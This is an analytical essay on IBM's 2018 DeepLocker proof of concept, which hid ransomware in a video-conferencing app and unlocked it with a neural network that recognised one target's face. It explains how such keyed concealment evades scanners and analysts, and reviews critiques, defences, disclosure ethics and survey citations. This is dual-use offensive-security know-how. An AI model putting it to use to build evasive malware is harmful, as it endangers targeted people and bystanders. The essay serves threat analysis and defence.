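# DeepLocker as an example in the literature on malicious uses of AI

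## What was DeepLocker, and what did its makers claim?

DeepLocker is malicious software (malware) that three researchers at IBM Research built and presented in August 2018. It used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to keep an attack hidden inside an ordinary application until one chosen person sat in front of the camera. It was a proof of concept, which researchers build to show that something can be done, not to use on real victims. It appeared six months after the report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Writers on the malicious use of AI, meaning the deliberate use of AI to compromise the security of a person, group or society, have often cited it since.

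DeepLocker's makers were Dhilung Kirat, Jiyong Jang and Marc Ph. Stoecklin, who then worked in IBM's Cognitive Cybersecurity Intelligence group in New York State. Stoecklin managed the group. IBM published a blog post about DeepLocker on 8 August 2018, and the next day Kirat, Jang and Stoecklin (2018) gave a talk, *DeepLocker*, at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. Some previews, including eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat*, listed the talk for 8 August.

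Stoecklin wrote the blog post in the first person and gave most of the press interviews, so the best-known phrases about DeepLocker are Stoecklin's. Jang co-wrote the work and co-presented the talk, but the surviving coverage seems to include no statement by Jang alone. In a TechRepublic interview by Patterson (2018), *How Weaponized Ai Creates A Novel Breed Of Cyber-Attacks*, every answer is credited to the three researchers jointly. Accounts differ on who led the project. IBM Research's staff page *Dhilung Kirat* credits Kirat, while a Reuters report carried by NDTV called Stoecklin the lead researcher.

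### How the concealment works

The payload is the part of a malicious program that does the harm. The trigger condition is what must be true before the payload runs, such as the presence of a particular person. An attacker who wants to hit one target and go unnoticed everywhere else has to hide both.

In the blog post, IBM (2018) presented DeepLocker as the latest step in a long contest between malware writers and the defenders trying to detect their programs. Virus writers of the late 1980s and early 1990s varied their code so that scanners could not match it against known patterns. Later ones encrypted the payload, and defenders responded with sandboxes, isolated machines for running suspicious programs and observing their behavior. Malware writers then had their programs check for signs of a sandbox and stay inactive if they found any. The last step before DeepLocker was malware that looks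 for its target. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, searched for industrial control systems from one manufacturer, with certain hardware and software. Analysts could still find such targeting conditions by inspecting a program's code, configuration files or network traffic, and Stoecklin wrote that this was true even of very recent targeted malware.

DeepLocker hides an encrypted payload in a harmless-looking application. While the application runs, a neural network analyses the images or sound it receives. For nearly everybody, the application simply does its normal job. When the network recognises the target, its output supplies the key that decrypts the payload, and the attack begins. An analyst cannot run the payload by deleting this check, as they could with an ordinary "if" statement, because the key is produced only when the network recognises the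 target.

The neural network matters because it is a black box, meaning that people can observe its outputs but find it hard to tell from its internal numbers why it produced them. Stoecklin argued that nobody could try every possible input to find the one that unlocks the payload. On this account, an analyst who had only the network would not know what class of target triggers it (faces or some other visual cue), which specific target does (whose face), or what the payload would do once triggered.

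### The demonstration and its aims

For the conference, the team hid the WannaCry ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) in a video-conferencing application. They trained the network to recognise one person's face, and the application fed it snapshots from the camera. According to the Reuters report, they used publicly available photographs of a sample target. IBM said that antivirus engines and sandboxes did not detect the malware. But neither the blog post nor the abstract of the talk, IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), names the products or gives the number of tests, so it is hard to know how demanding the trial was.

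Besides faces, the researchers listed voice, location and features of the computer itself as ways to identify a target. In an interview for SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology*, IBM suggested that a network could learn the reporter's writing style and react to a computer that held enough documents written in that style. As an example of how such malware could be delivered, IBM cited CCleaner, a utility that attackers had infected before millions of people downloaded it. Stoecklin asked readers to imagine an application on millions of computers that attacked only its intended victim, but the demonstration used just one payload, one application and one face.

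Stoecklin said the team wanted the talk to warn that AI-powered threats of this sort were coming "very soon", show that attackers could already build malware that gets past common defences, and help defenders reduce the risk. Nobody had seen real attackers use such malware, but Stoecklin said the team would not be surprised if someone already were, and told Reuters that such attacks might come to light two or three years later.

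That forecast is hard to test. If the concealment works as well as IBM said, a lack of sightings is weak evidence that nobody is using it. It is still some evidence, because somebody may notice the harm when a payload runs, and ransomware displays a ransom demand to the victim.

### Was it a new kind of malware?

Stoecklin wrote that DeepLocker took a "fundamentally different approach" from all other current evasive and targeted malware. A good part of that approach was a twenty-year-old technique that security specialists call environmental keying. It means locking a payload with a key derived from features of the intended target, so that the payload opens only there.

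Riordan and Schneier (1998), in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, proposed environmental key generation for programs that travel through networks their owners do not trust. Such a program carries encrypted instructions and searches its surroundings for the data that make up the key. Until it finds them, neither the program nor anyone who takes it apart can read the instructions. Most of the uses they proposed were innocent. An inventor, for example, could search a patent database without revealing the invention to the database's owner. But they also foresaw a "directed virus" with special instructions that would open only inside one company's network and stay hidden from anyone who examined the virus without knowing the target. By the time the paper appeared, Riordan had moved to IBM's research laboratory in Zurich.

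Real attackers used the technique well before 2018. In August 2012 the security company Kaspersky (2012) described Gauss, a state-sponsored espionage toolkit with more than 2,500 recorded infections, most of them in the Middle East. One part of Gauss travelled on USB sticks and carried an encrypted payload. On each new computer it tried to build the key from details of the system, including the name of a program folder that had to begin with a character from an extended set such as Arabic or Hebrew. Kaspersky's analysts could not decrypt the payload or work out its purpose, and asked the public for help, as Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) also reported. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, now has an entry for the technique, *Execution Guardrails*, which lists ten groups and programs as examples.

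Gauss is a problem for IBM's claim because it was targeted malware, six years older than DeepLocker and with no AI in it, whose exact trigger and payload professional analysts had been unable to determine. Environmental keying already concealed two of the three things that DeepLocker was supposed to conceal, the specific target and the payload. Concealing the third, the class of target, is more plausibly new. Kaspersky could at least see that Gauss checked folder names, whereas a neural network's internal numbers do not show so plainly what it is looking for. Even so, an application that passes camera snapshots to a network reveals that the cue is visual.

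The neural network adds the ability to use inputs that vary. A folder name can go straight into a key because it is the same every time a program reads it. An image of a face changes with the light, the angle and the expression, and an ordinary cryptographic key fails if even a small part of the input differs. Wichs notes in *Cryptography with Weak, Noisy, Leaky and Tempered Keys* that each fresh scan of a biometric usually brings in some noise. A trained network can give the same answer for many different pictures of one person, so DeepLocker extended environmental keying from machines to people, and from exact matches to approximate ones. That is a real advance, though a smaller one than "fundamentally different" suggests.

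The advance may also introduce a weakness. Riordan and Schneier warned that anyone who has both the program and the environment that activates it can learn all its secrets. They also worried about dictionary attacks, in which an analyst tries one likely key after another. If public photographs are enough to train the network, an analyst who suspects a particular target can also find photographs of that person and, in principle, show them to the network. Trying a few hundred politicians or company heads is much easier than trying every possible face, which may be hopeless, as Stoecklin said.

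### The chance of hitting the wrong person

In its entry on environmental keying, MITRE advises defenders not to try to block the technique, partly because it may protect computers that the attacker did not mean to hit. Keying to a face gives bystanders less protection, because the neural network matches approximately and can mistake one person for another, a kind of error that exact matching largely avoids.

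An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a million people use the application, and that the network mistakes a stranger for the target in 1 case out of 100,000. This is its false-match rate. The expected number of wrong people who set off the payload is then

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

If the errors are independent, the chance that no bystander sets off the payload is about 1 in 22,000. That assumes the network checks each user only once, but a video application would take many snapshots. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches, but the network would then miss the real target more often. A second condition would help the attacker more. If the payload also required a location that only one user in a thousand shares, the expected number of wrong victims would fall from 10 to 0.01, provided that location and resemblance to the target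 are unrelated. IBM made a similar point when it told SecurityWeek that a few details together could single out anyone in the world.

Wrong matches would reduce secrecy as well as precision, because each one would unlock the payload on the computer of someone who was not a target and might well report it. The claim that such malware could sit undetected on millions of machines therefore depends on the error rate. IBM gave no error rate in the blog post or the abstract, and SecurityWeek, eWEEK and Reuters did not report one. The most likely places to find one are the analysis chapter and the closing face detection chapter in the recording of the talk, Black Hat's *DeepLocker*.

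### Defences and doubts

IBM's proposals for defence were mostly general. Stoecklin recommended using AI in detection tools, moving beyond fixed rules towards automation and reasoning, and deceiving attacks so that they misfire or shut down. The most concrete suggestion was to monitor how applications behave across many users' devices and raise an alarm when a new application does something unexpected.

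That last proposal does not require understanding the neural network, and industry critics built on this point. G DATA (2018), an antivirus company, replied that DeepLocker was "not a fundamental problem", because malware of this type still uses files and software libraries that a scanner can detect. It suggested that calls to machine-learning libraries could be one warning sign. This sign looks weak on its own. Kirat had already told eWEEK that many ordinary applications contain machine-learning models, so one more would not stand out.

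G DATA's argument from behaviour is stronger. According to Bizety's *IBM Research and the Looming Threat of AI-Powered Cyber-Attacks*, G DATA's software intervenes when a process suddenly starts to encrypt large amounts of data without any action by the user. DeepLocker hides a payload only until it runs, so WannaCry would then behave as it usually does. A payload that acted quickly or quietly would be harder to stop in this way, and SecurityWeek raised the possibility of one that wipes the target's computer along with the evidence. Both companies had a commercial interest in their positions, since G DATA was selling existing products and IBM was promoting the need for new ones.

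Others doubted that anyone would bother with such an attack. The analyst Chris Gonsalves told Burt (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk*, that an attacker would have to work hard to reach a single, well-documented victim, and called this "nation-state level tradecraft". Most criminals want as many paying victims as possible before defenders shut them down. Stoecklin had written that the method, unlike the malware of nation states, was feasible in the civilian and commercial world. The two views are compatible, since free tools can make an attack feasible for criminals without making it worth the effort.

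The most sweeping criticism came from Ilia Kolochenko, the head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, who, according to SecurityWeek, did not believe that DeepLocker would be undetectable. Kolochenko said that AI was still far from outperforming a criminal hacker's brain, that it would not invent substantially new hacking techniques, and that existing defences could reliably deal with whatever it did produce. His remarks concern AI hacking in general and do not discuss hidden triggers. His prediction about new techniques fits the history of environmental keying fairly well. His confidence in existing defences is harder to accept, because Gauss had kept its payload from Kaspersky's analysts using only conventional cryptography.

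## How does DeepLocker relate to the February 2018 report on malicious use?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) could not have cited DeepLocker, because IBM presented DeepLocker six months after the report came out. The report grew out of a two-day workshop on "bad actor risks" in AI, which Miles Brundage of Oxford and Shahar Avin of Cambridge chaired in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, research institutes, companies and a digital-rights group.

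The report could have influenced IBM, but there is little sign that it did. IBM Research's abstract for the talk uses the phrase "malicious use of AI", but neither the abstract nor IBM's blog post mentions the report. None of the report's 26 authors or the listed workshop participants gave IBM as an affiliation. The phrase is ordinary enough that security researchers could have chosen it independently. Only a citation in the slides or the recording of the talk would show a direct link. It seems more likely that both groups were reacting to the same developments, especially free machine-learning tools and the example of Stuxnet.

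### What the report predicted

Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, by the intent to compromise security, so they left out accidental harms, indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and careless races between developers who mean no harm. They considered technology that already existed, if only as an early research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. DeepLocker falls well within the report's subject because it demonstrated how others might misuse AI. It was not itself a malicious use by the report's definition, since its makers did not set out to harm anyone.

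The authors expected three changes unless defences kept up:

- Existing threats would expand. AI can do some jobs more cheaply than people can, and software is easy to copy, so more attackers could afford a given attack, carry it out more often, and aim it at people who had not been worth the trouble before.
- New threats would appear, either because AI can do things that people cannot or because defenders' own AI systems bring new weaknesses with them.
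- The typical character of threats would alter. Attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

Much of the reasoning behind the third prediction concerns labour. Ordinary phishing sends the same deceptive message to huge numbers of people and makes money even though very few fall for it. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person and works better, but someone skilled has to research each victim. Attackers therefore have to trade scale against effectiveness and precision. If AI does the research and the writing, they can have more of all three.

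The authors made a different argument about attribution, which was that automation lets an attacker stay away from the scene, as when someone sends an autonomous weapon to kill a person instead of going with a gun. They expected attacks on AI systems to become common because these systems were spreading and nobody had solved their known problems. For instance, attackers can corrupt the data a system learns from or craft inputs that it will misread.

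### The evidence in 2018

These were forecasts, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, although they added that investigators may struggle to tell AI from human labour or simple automation. The publicly disclosed offensive uses of AI were all experiments by "white hat" researchers, who attack systems to improve security. For example, researchers at ZeroFox had built a program that wrote tailored tweets to lure people into clicking a link. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author of the report, had helped to train a program that altered malware until antivirus tools no longer detected it.

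The February 2018 report also cites a survey of Black Hat conference attendees, in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within the next 12 months. The survey measured opinion, and Cylance, the company behind it, sold AI-based antivirus software. It dates from 2017, so the 12 months were over or nearly over when IBM presented DeepLocker at the same conference. Menn (2018) reported for Reuters, in *New genre of artificial intelligence programs take computer hacking to another level*, that nobody had yet claimed to have caught malware that clearly relied on AI. DeepLocker did not change this, because it was another white-hat experiment. The situation has changed a great deal since then. IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, summarised in IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed enterprise security problem*, classed one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled.

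### Where DeepLocker fits the predictions

Fine targeting is the closest match between DeepLocker and the report. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of drones that use facial recognition to kill particular people in a crowd, and DeepLocker does something comparable in software. But they expected finely targeted attacks to spread because AI would make it easier to find and study targets. DeepLocker's user has already chosen the victim, and the neural network only recognises that person once the malware reaches them.

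A passage in the report's discussion of new threats is a less obvious match, but it comes closer to DeepLocker than any of the report's scenarios for digital attacks. The report points out that a virus inside a computer with no network connection cannot receive orders, as with Stuxnet, and suggests that AI could steer malware where no human can. DeepLocker works this way. According to eWEEK, Stoecklin said that it was entirely self-contained, so defenders could not catch it by looking for calls to an attacker's server. Stuxnet, however, used fixed checks and no AI.

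Menn also saw evidence for the expansion of threats, writing that DeepLocker put precision like Stuxnet's within reach of people with far fewer resources than a government. The use of free software supports this. But professional security researchers at IBM put the pieces together, and neither the blog post nor the abstract reports a trial with anyone less skilled. An attacker would also have to get the infected application onto the victim's computer.

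The case that DeepLocker would make attribution difficult is weaker than it looks, because investigators do not rely on the payload alone. Kaspersky described Gauss as state-sponsored without ever managing to open its encrypted payload. Investigators can also ask how the infected application reached the public and, once the attack has happened, who would want to harm that particular victim, since a precisely chosen target may be a clue. DeepLocker would make attribution harder mainly by hiding the payload's code, at least until it runs. SecurityWeek went further, arguing that attribution "becomes almost impossible" with such a tool, and that if Stuxnet's payload had been inside something like DeepLocker, it would almost certainly never have escaped or been reverse-engineered. The claim about reverse-engineering is more plausible than the one about escape, because encrypting a payload does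 not stop the file that carries it from spreading.

DeepLocker does not fit the prediction about weaknesses in AI systems, because it does not attack an AI system. It relies on neural networks being hard to interpret, but the network it uses belongs to the attacker. The report's closest parallel is the backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in somebody else's model. Like DeepLocker, a backdoored model behaves normally until it meets a trigger. The harm then comes from the model's wrong answer, whereas DeepLocker's network gives a correct answer that unlocks a separate program.

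### The trade-off between scale and effectiveness

The report's central worry about cybersecurity was that an attacker with a given amount of skill and money could carry out more attacks, and larger ones. DeepLocker does not show this. Suppose that attacking n people costs

F + cn,

where F is the cost of building the tools and c is the cost of the skilled work that each victim requires. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to push c down. With DeepLocker, somebody has to pick each victim, collect photographs and train a network to recognise the face, so c stays about where it was and may even rise. Putting the application on a million computers multiplies the copies of the program without adding to the number of intended victims.

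With a broader trigger, one trained network might serve for many victims. IBM told SecurityWeek that the malware could single out a group or a company by looking for a particular application. However, the demonstration used only one face as its trigger, and a fixed check can look for an installed application without AI.

Later work illustrates the worry better than DeepLocker does. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* describes a prototype in which AI models find the victim's sensitive files and write the attack code, for about 70 US cents per attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) repeats the 2018 prediction almost exactly: attackers can now go after niche systems they used to ignore because each took too much manual effort.

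### The cleaning robot

The closest parallel to DeepLocker in the report is a fictional physical attack. A cleaning robot of the same brand that the German finance ministry uses enters the ministry's car park at night, follows two of the ministry's own robots into a lift and parks beside them. On the day of the attack, it collects litter and sweeps corridors like the others. When its camera detects the finance minister, it stops cleaning and drives towards her, and a bomb hidden inside it explodes, killing her and wounding staff nearby. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid in cash, and have no further leads.

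The robot, like the application carrying DeepLocker, does its normal job until it detects one particular person. But anyone who opened the robot would find the bomb and could remove it without knowing whom it was meant for, whereas an analyst who opened DeepLocker would find only an encrypted payload. The robot is also a single machine placed in the right building, while IBM imagined an application on millions of computers. The fictional investigators fail because of the cash, which has nothing to do with AI.

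Brundage and colleagues imagined an ordinary device that waits until it recognizes a particular face. But they said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, so it would be an exaggeration to say they predicted DeepLocker.

### Should researchers publish such demonstrations?

Two of the report's four recommendations bear on what IBM did. One is that AI researchers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm, and should contact those affected when they foresee harm. Another is that the field should adopt good practices from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security. The report's main example was red teaming, in which experts attack an organisation's systems to find the weak points. The report said that many worries about AI and cyberattacks were still hypothetical, and that red teaming could show how much skill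 an attack takes and how well attacks and defences work in practice.

DeepLocker did some of this by turning a hypothetical attack into a working program. But the blog post and the abstract do not record how long the work took or how much expertise it needed. Without the names of the antivirus products, other people also cannot learn much about which defences failed.

Stoecklin justified the work by arguing that the industry could not wait for real attacks before preparing. As IBM's blog post put it, "we need to examine the virus to create the 'vaccine'". The analogy is slightly off, because doctors usually examine a virus that is already making people ill, while IBM had not seen anything like DeepLocker in the wild and had to build it first. A closer comparison is gain-of-function research, in which biologists make an organism more dangerous to understand a threat. Brundage and colleagues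 cited biologists' argument over how much of that research to disclose as a model of healthy debate.

There is a reasonable case for publishing. The components were already public, and a capable attacker could have combined them without IBM's help. Defenders are unlikely to prepare for a technique they have never heard of. Publication also lets others criticize a claim. G DATA could raise its objections only because IBM had described the attack.

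But a demonstration also gives attackers ideas, and private disclosure, the usual compromise in computer security, does not help much here. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product normally tells the manufacturer privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. DeepLocker is a technique, with no single manufacturer to warn or patch to wait for, so attackers and defenders heard about it at the same time.

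The report suggested pre-publication risk assessment for such cases, in which researchers would consider what could happen if a capability became widely available before deciding how much to publish. It described a spectrum of openness that runs from a vague description, through an outline of the program, to full code with trained models and tutorials. The less researchers share, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, though this also slows legitimate work. Brundage and colleagues noted that security researchers often publish a proof of concept instead of a fully working exploit. IBM's blog post is near the cautious end of the spectrum, since it explains the idea but gives no code. Neither the post nor the abstract mentions a risk assessment.

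That kind of caution may protect less than it used to. In *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs IBM's adversary simulation team, reviews the long argument over publishing offensive tools. Critics can point to Mimikatz, which state-backed attackers were using regularly almost as soon as its author released it. Supporters reply that defenders need the same tools and that skilled attackers will work out the techniques anyway. Fussell has generally thought sharing among professionals worth the risk, but he doubts this will stay true, because AI models learn from public write-ups and help people with little experience act on them. If he is right, turning a description into working code is getting easier, and publishing only the description holds back fewer people. Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups.

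In 2018, Brundage and colleagues proposed that trusted organisations share hazardous capabilities only among themselves. OpenAI now does a version of this with its cybersecurity models. It offers them in separate tiers for defensive work and for authorised attack research, according to Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026).

Keeping DeepLocker secret would probably have achieved little. Its core technique had been published twenty years earlier, which limits the harm IBM could do by describing it but also makes the warning less valuable. Brundage and colleagues thought that restrictions could reduce the risk from less capable attackers, but that determined and well-funded ones would obtain the code, by espionage if necessary. If Gonsalves was right that attacks like DeepLocker suit nation states, restrictions would have done little to stop the most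 likely users.

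## How have surveys of offensive AI used DeepLocker?

Academics surveying offensive AI, meaning AI used to carry out or improve an attack, had few examples to work with in the years after 2018. DeepLocker was one of them, and it is the only attack that Kaloudi and Li name in the abstract of *The AI-Based Cyber Threat Landscape*, their 2020 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*. They write there that attacks like DeepLocker "have demonstrated the intentional use of AI for harmful purposes".

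That sentence in the abstract is a slight overstatement. DeepLocker's makers demonstrated that someone could use AI for harm in this way, not that anyone had. The error matters more because later authors repeated the sentence almost word for word.

In their review of earlier work, Kaloudi and Li place IBM's research on AI-powered attacks alongside the February 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. They credit the report with showing what sorts of attacks to expect, but say that nobody had yet explained systematically how attackers could misuse AI, which their own survey was meant to do with worked examples. DeepLocker therefore became part of the evidence for the kind of threat the report had forecast.

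### Eleven case studies

Kaloudi and Li first searched Google Scholar manually and found more than 27 candidate papers on particular attacks. They read these in full and excluded 21, which left six. Many of the excluded papers were about people manipulating an AI system's inputs by hand, while the survey was about attacks that themselves use AI to learn. Kaloudi and Li then followed citations backwards and forwards from the six papers and from eight earlier surveys and classifications, and found five more.

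Researchers built all eleven of the resulting cases, and none comes from a real attack. A Google Scholar search was very unlikely to find real attacks, since criminals do not publish their methods there. Kaloudi and Li asked how the malicious use of AI will change the threat landscape, but the eleven demonstrations can show only what had become possible by 2019, not which of these attacks criminals would find worthwhile.

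Kaloudi and Li sorted the cases into five categories. The last column of the table below is this report's addition. It applies a distinction from IBM's slides for the Black Hat talk to Kaloudi and Li's descriptions of each case.

| Category | Case studies | Does the malicious program contain a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-generation malware | DeepLocker; malware that learns how to disrupt a computing centre's cooling | Yes, both |
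| Voice synthesis | Phone spyware that imitates its owner's voice to give commands | Apparently |
| Password-based attacks | Two programs that learn to guess passwords | No |
| Social bots | Programs that write tailored tweets, phishing addresses and fake restaurant reviews | No |
| Adversarial training | Programs that disguise malware, invent domain names for it, or break into web databases | Mostly no; malware could carry the domain generator |

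### AI-aided and AI-embedded attacks

IBM calls an attack AI-aided if the attacker uses AI to prepare or run it, and AI-embedded if the malicious program itself contains an AI model. Most of the eleven cases are AI-aided. An attacker can train a password guesser at home and use only the list of guesses it produces, so the victim's computer never runs any AI.

DeepLocker illustrates this distinction well because it is a clear example of the second kind. Without its neural network, it has no key and its payload stays encrypted. The phone spyware probably counts as well, but less clearly. It uses a model to judge from the phone's sensors when the owner will not notice a spoken command. Kaloudi and Li also describe an older attack that waited until night, when the owner was not using the phone, so a fixed rule could replace the spyware's model, though less effectively.

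Surveys have used the terms inconsistently. Kaloudi and Li use "AI-aided" only for the stage of an attack in which the attacker prepares the weapon, and their example is the program that writes fake reviews. Two years later, in *The Emerging Threat of Ai-driven Cyber Attacks*, Guembe, Azeta and colleagues (2022) applied the term to a stage they call "access and penetration", which includes password guessing and solving the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

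*The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2021) instead classifies offensive AI by where the attacker trains a model and where it runs, either inside the victim's organisation or elsewhere. DeepLocker's makers trained its network in advance, and the network runs on the victim's machine. This classification is close to IBM's distinction, and it is useful in practice because defenders can look for a model that runs on the victim's premises.

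*Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI that an attacker uses as a tool from AI used as an assistant. A tool does one narrow job and takes expertise, data and computing power to build. An assistant is a general system such as ChatGPT, which an attacker can misuse without building anything. By these definitions, DeepLocker is a tool, as are the other ten cases in Kaloudi and Li's survey, all of which predate ChatGPT.

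Surveys also define offensive AI differently. Mirsky and colleagues include attacks on AI systems, as does *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (Girhepuje, Verma and Raina, 2024). Schröer and colleagues reserve the term for the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, and call exploiting a model's weaknesses "adversarial AI". DeepLocker illustrates offensive AI under either definition, which may be another reason it is convenient to cite.

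### What, how, when, where and defence

Kaloudi and Li ask the same five questions about every case: what the attacker wants, how AI helps, at what stage of the attack it helps, where the attack strikes and with what effect, and what defences exist.

The surveys' answers on "what" and "how" follow IBM's account, in which a single neural network both hides the trigger condition and unlocks the payload. The surveys add that the malware stays inactive for everyone except the intended target but, like IBM, give no error rate.

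Kaloudi and Li confuse DeepLocker's carrier with its target. They describe the video-conferencing application as the target in which the attacker conceals the payload, and their summary table lists "video conferencing applications" as DeepLocker's target. The application only carried the payload, and the target was the person in front of the camera. In most other rows, the same column names the thing under attack, such as password systems or voice assistants, so someone who read only the table could conclude that DeepLocker was a threat to video-conferencing software.

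They write that no defences had been implemented, and repeat two of the IBM team's suggestions: limiting applications' access to sensors, and deceiving the malware so that it misfires. Limiting sensor access would directly obstruct DeepLocker, since its network cannot recognise a face without pictures. But it would not help much with a video-conferencing application, which users have good reason to give camera access. The entry does not discuss G DATA's reply that existing behavioural monitoring would catch a payload like WannaCry once it ran.

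### Does DeepLocker have a command-and-control stage?

To answer "when", Kaloudi and Li use the Cyber Kill Chain, a model of attacks that analysts at Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The model is meant to help defenders find places to interrupt an attack.

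They assign DeepLocker's concealment to delivery, the stage in which the weapon has to reach the target without anyone detecting it. This is reasonable, although the attacker encrypts the payload and trains the network earlier, during weaponization. They assign the unlocking to command and control, and this is harder to defend. By their own definition, the attacker in that stage sets up a channel for manipulating the target remotely. DeepLocker needs no such channel, as Stoecklin stressed in 2018. Kaloudi and Li know this, because later in the survey they write that with AI "no C2 channel will be needed", and give DeepLocker as the example. (C2 is the usual abbreviation for command and control.)

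Exploitation seems a better fit for DeepLocker than the stage in which an attacker usually sends the order to begin, since Kaloudi and Li define exploitation as the stage in which the payload runs on the target system. One could still file DeepLocker under the other stage because its neural network triggers the attack in place of that order. But this does not help a defender, who would look for suspicious network traffic at that stage and find none.

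Some of this looseness comes from sorting attacks by stage. Kaloudi and Li place MalGAN, a program that alters malware until detectors miss it, in the delivery stage, while Schröer and colleagues place it in weaponization. Both choices are defensible, because the attacker alters the malware during weaponization and benefits during delivery.

The survey ends with an invented attack on a city's electricity grid that uses DeepLocker's methods twice. The attacker takes over devices that collect data from smart meters, hides the payload as DeepLocker does, and has the malware determine automatically when to unlock it. DeepLocker is an odd model for this attack because the attacker wants to infect as many devices as possible, whereas DeepLocker was designed to spare everyone but one person. The targets are also machines, which ordinary environmental keying can often recognise without a neural network.

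### How the claims grew

IBM's blog post said that AI made DeepLocker's trigger conditions "almost impossible to reverse engineer". Kaloudi and Li introduce the same work by saying that it is "impossible to be detected using traditional techniques". They drop "almost" and replace a claim about reverse engineering with one about detection. The detection claim has some basis, but IBM's trial against unnamed products cannot show that detection is impossible. Elsewhere in the entry they stay closer to IBM's wording and call the network "very hard to decipher or reverse engineer".

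Guembe and colleagues' review looks more systematic than Kaloudi and Li's. They found 936 papers in databases and other sources, removed 417 duplicates, rejected 309 by title and another 164 after reading the full text, and kept 46. Their introduction repeats the sentence from Kaloudi and Li's abstract with small changes, such as "negative objectives" instead of "harmful purposes". They cite Kaloudi and Li at the end of the passage, together with two other surveys.

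The largest change concerns who is using the technique. Guembe and colleagues describe the concealment correctly, but they say criminals "are now" using it, and the source they cite is IBM's talk. IBM had only demonstrated the technique in a laboratory and had no example of a criminal using it.

They also count DeepLocker three times, giving it three of the ten rows in their tables for reconnaissance, delivery, and command and control. A reader who skims these tables might mistake one demonstration for three. The reconnaissance entry describes DeepLocker as a way of profiling targets, which is wrong because the attacker has already chosen the victim.

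In their command-and-control table, Guembe and colleagues class DeepLocker as "intelligent self-learning malware". But its network had finished learning before it was put into the application, and nothing in IBM's account suggests that it went on learning afterwards. The mistake may have started with Kaloudi and Li, who use DeepLocker to illustrate a category of attack in which AI learns independently from its surroundings. Guembe and colleagues adapted their version of the kill chain from Kaloudi and Li's survey. They also repeat its contradiction about command and control, writing that criminals who use AI need no command-and-control channel while listing DeepLocker as a command-and-control attack.

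Two of their other citations of the IBM talk have little to do with it. One supports an estimate that cyberattacks cost the world economy about 400 billion dollars a year. The other supports a passage on AI-driven denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it fails, something DeepLocker does not do. They seem to cite the talk here as a general reference for the idea that AI makes attacks worse.

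Mirsky and colleagues describe DeepLocker without the exaggeration found in some other surveys. In a single sentence that does not name it, they say that IBM researchers at Black Hat in 2018 showed how malware can trigger itself by using deep learning to recognise a victim's face, voice or other attributes. This is accurate and does not claim that the malware is undetectable. But they do not cite the talk, so a reader would have to work out which one they mean.

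### Detection, analysis and attribution

Much of the exaggeration comes from conflating separate claims. Malware is hard to detect if defenders do not notice it, hard to analyse if they have a copy but cannot tell what it does or whom it targets, and hard to attribute if they cannot tell who sent it. Malware can pose one of these difficulties without the others. Kaspersky detected Gauss and attributed it to a state without ever decrypting its payload.

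IBM's best argument was about analysis, but Kaloudi and Li extend it to detection. In their electricity-grid scenario, they say that the payload can evade detection because "the identification of malware by reverse-engineering is difficult to perform". However, defenders can become suspicious of a program without reverse-engineering it, based on where it came from, what it contains or how it behaves.

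Mirsky and colleagues take nearly the opposite view on detection. They argue that deep-learning models are easy to detect when an attacker moves them into an organisation's network or runs them there, because the models are large and need considerable computing power. They expected detection to become harder as such models spread. Their argument is convincing for a model found on a server that has no reason to have one, but it is weaker for DeepLocker, whose neural network sat inside a video application, where some image processing is normal. Detecting a model there seems neither easy nor impossible.

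They also asked 22 experts, half from academia and half from industry and government, to rate the ways an attacker could use AI against an organisation. From the answers they calculated a threat score,

T = H × (P + A) / 2D,

where H is the harm done, P the attacker's gain from using AI, A how easily the attacker can achieve it, and D how easily defenders can defeat it. Stealth came out as the least threatening of seven broad categories. The authors suggest that this is because attackers cannot test their evasion methods inside the real network and so risk discovery.

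Mirsky and colleagues class DeepLocker under "attack adaptation" rather than stealth, so this result does not count against it. Attack adaptation is a form of automation in which malware adjusts to unfamiliar surroundings and finds its target. It ranked ninth of 32 capabilities overall and tenth among the academics, but the industry group left it out of its top ten. The survey had few respondents, and Mirsky and colleagues put its margin of error at about 20%, so the exact rank means little. The experts were also rating a broad capability, of which DeepLocker was one example.

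The surveys are more careful about attribution than SecurityWeek was in 2018. Kaloudi and Li use the phrase "difficult to attribute" only when summarising what Brundage and colleagues predicted about future attacks in general. They do not apply it to DeepLocker, and neither do Guembe and colleagues or Mirsky and colleagues.

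## What have policy reports drawn from DeepLocker, and has later evidence supported them?

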